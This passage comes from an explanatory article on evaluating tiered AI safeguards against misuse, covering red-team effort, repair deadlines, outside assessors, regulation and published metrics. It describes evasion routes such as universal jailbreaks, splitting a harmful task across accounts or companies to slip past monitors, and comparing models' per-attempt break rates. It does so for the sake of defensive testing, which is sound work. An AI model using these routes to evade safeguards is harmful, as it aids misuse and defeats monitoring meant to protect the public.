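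Averages can make a tier look safer than it is. The table assumes that every attacker needs exactly 350 hours to evade the strict tier. If finding a jailbreak is partly luck, with the same chance in every hour, some attackers will find one within days. The average could still be 350 hours, but the model would add about $11 million a year, more than twice the limit. A developer should therefore publish the fastest time as well as the average.

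A red team that finds nothing also gives only limited assurance. Under the same assumption about luck, testers would have to spend about 1,050 hours without a success to show with 95% confidence that a success takes at least 350 hours on average.

Red teams cannot measure how many attackers there are or how long they would persist, so those numbers come from expert judgement. Doubling the number of attackers in the example raises the strict tier's added damage to $8 million. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally more helpful than no model. Anyone judging a scheme should ask for the estimate under both high and low assumptions, and be wary of a tier that passes only under the favourable ones.

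#### Harm before repair

Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers don't have to find their own, so the harm depends on how quickly the developer detects and repairs the failure. In the example, 300 hours of work takes seven and a half weeks at 40 hours a week. If detection and repair take 13 weeks, anyone who starts within five and a half weeks of publication has time to finish. About two attempts would begin in that period, and since 20% of attackers would persist, the expected damage before the repair is about $4.2 million. If detection and repair take four weeks, nobody who starts after publication can finish, although people who were already partway through might.

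Clymer and colleagues ran a similar simulation with illustrative numbers. After a universal jailbreak appeared, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a one-month repair was fast enough. They acknowledge that the method is hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few requests or can do the damage in days.

Repair deadlines could also depend on how serious a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system from the Frontier Model Forum that developers might use to set these deadlines.

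### What attackers can do from the weakest tier

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), testing safeguards together can reveal weaknesses between components that each work well alone. Testing a tiered scheme this way means letting the red team choose its own route of attack.

Testing for displacement requires two groups of similarly skilled testers working toward the same safe stand-in for a harmful goal. One group can use every public tier, including the fallback model, and the other can use only open-weight models. If the first group does much better, the developer's weakest route is giving attackers uplift, even if the strict tier did well in its own test. The comparison also prevents false alarms over results like Trajectory Labs' exploits, which relied on a weaker model for crucial parts.

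Testers should also divide one task among several accounts to see whether the developer's monitoring links the accounts. A monitor that catches 90% of attacks within a single session may catch far fewer when each account contains only two or three harmless-looking steps. If the testers divide the task between two companies' models, neither company can see all of it. A developer can't fix that alone, but the test shows how much companies could gain by sharing signs of misuse.

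Safeguards also vary between companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt will break a model's chemical-weapons safeguards. In November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 13% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a 44% chance with Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and these rates don't measure how much harm the answers could do. But they suggest that a persistent attacker would gain by trying models from different companies.

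A developer that releases its model's weights can't repair a safeguard on copies people have already downloaded, so it can't use the argument about one-month repairs. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in current regulation.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting services, which could run their own checks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require these services to secure the systems they control. If that requirement included checks for misuse, there would be fewer ways to use these models without safeguards, but it wouldn't cover someone who runs a model on their own hardware.

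### Whether the results hold after release

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working after release. It has months to search and can look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit.

A developer should rerun a fixed set of attacks whenever it changes a model, classifier, threshold or fallback. SecureBio found through repeated tests that a model's refusals can change substantially within a week, so test results from launch may not apply to the current system.

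Between changes, the developer can send known dangerous requests through every tier each day to confirm that the checks are running. Sending 100 requests through each of ten tiers would add 1,000 requests a day, or 0.01% of the traffic on a service that handles 10 million a day. Such a test might have helped Anthropic discover its classifier gap in less than eleven months, if the test requests had covered the affected traffic.

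### Outside assessors and their limits

Government institutes have tested some of these safeguards. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, and researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before its return in July. These institutes don't rely on developers for income but may rely on them for access to models. The Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in regulation.

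*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. If evaluators fail to break a safeguard in three days without knowing how it works, that is weak evidence that an attacker with three months would also fail.

Two companies have since given some assessors more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

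In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Some redactions are reasonable, because a detailed account of a safeguard's weakness would help attackers. But delaying disclosure can leave customers relying on a tier that an assessor has already broken. One solution is to tell regulators and affected customers immediately and publish the details after the repair.

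Assessors can also say whether the redacted information was important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, none of it was. For that pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot examined the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies, so it isn't evidence that their public tiers resist misuse.

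In the summary of a September paper, GovAI says that embedded assessments allow deeper study of risks that depend on a company's internal systems. A tiered scheme has several such systems, including the sorter, the vetting process and the account records. Even an excellent assessor could fail to test the tier that attackers would choose if the assessment covers only the flagship model.

### What the law requires

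Under the EU's AI Act, the risk-management measures in the code of practice for general-purpose models should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The 2025 code calls for signatories' safeguards to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks. This supports stronger protection where the stakes are higher, but it doesn't specify how many hours of attack a tier must withstand. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. European rules may loosen. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Brussels has agreed to scale back rules much like the ones OpenAI wants in the United States.

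California's Senate Bill 53 holds companies to their own published commitments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. By August 2026, three states had laws requiring safety frameworks. ARI (2026) adds that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, which developers can't design their tiers to meet.

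Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating a more general duty, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. US courts sometimes judge reasonableness with a formula from a 1947 barge case, under which a precaution should be taken if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. By that standard, a developer should pay $1 million for a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of $500 million in damage, because the expected saving is $5 million. Spending the same amount would be unreasonable for a tier where it prevented only $100,000 of expected damage.

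*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which names no author, is the US proposal that deals most directly with proportionality. It calls for a common hazard scale, with required safeguards at each level, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. They would model it on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners embedded at the companies with the most advanced models would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk.

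This would stop developers from choosing their own thresholds, and it would let outsiders compare companies. But the proposal sets protection by model, and doesn't say whether the rules could differ by subject or user. If they couldn't, a request for a recipe might need the same checks as a virology question. The timetable is also ambitious. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on an earlier proposal for federal rules, objected that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors don't yet exist. A hazard scale would need many of the same methods and assessors.

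### Figures to publish for each tier

Publishing exact results for every tier could show attackers which tier to choose. A developer can publish ranges for the most sensitive figures and give the exact values to regulators and outside assessors. The last column lists reasons to reject a tier or ask for more evidence.

| Figure | What to publish | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The models, subjects and users in the tier, its share of traffic, and its overhead relative to unguarded serving | Only a company-wide average |
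| Sorting | Share of known dangerous requests that reach the right tier, in plain words and in disguise, by severity | Tests with plain requests only |
| False positives | Share of harmless requests that the tier blocks or sends to a fallback | No separate figure for legitimate specialists |
| Attack effort | Number of testers, total hours, failures found, and the fastest and average time to a failure | Testers who knew less than a public attacker could learn |
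| Weakest route | What testers achieved by any route, including the fallback model and split accounts, compared with the best open-weight model | Testers confined to the strict tier |
| Repair | Average and slowest times to detect a failure and to repair it | A repair that takes longer than the attack |
| Added harm | Estimated harm per year under high and low assumptions, with the limit the developer has set | A tier that passes only under favourable assumptions |
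| Upkeep | Date of the latest test, changes since then, and any period when a safeguard wasn't running | A new model or classifier since the latest test |
| Outside check | The assessor, its scope, access and testing time, and any redactions or delays | No statement on whether redactions affected the conclusions |
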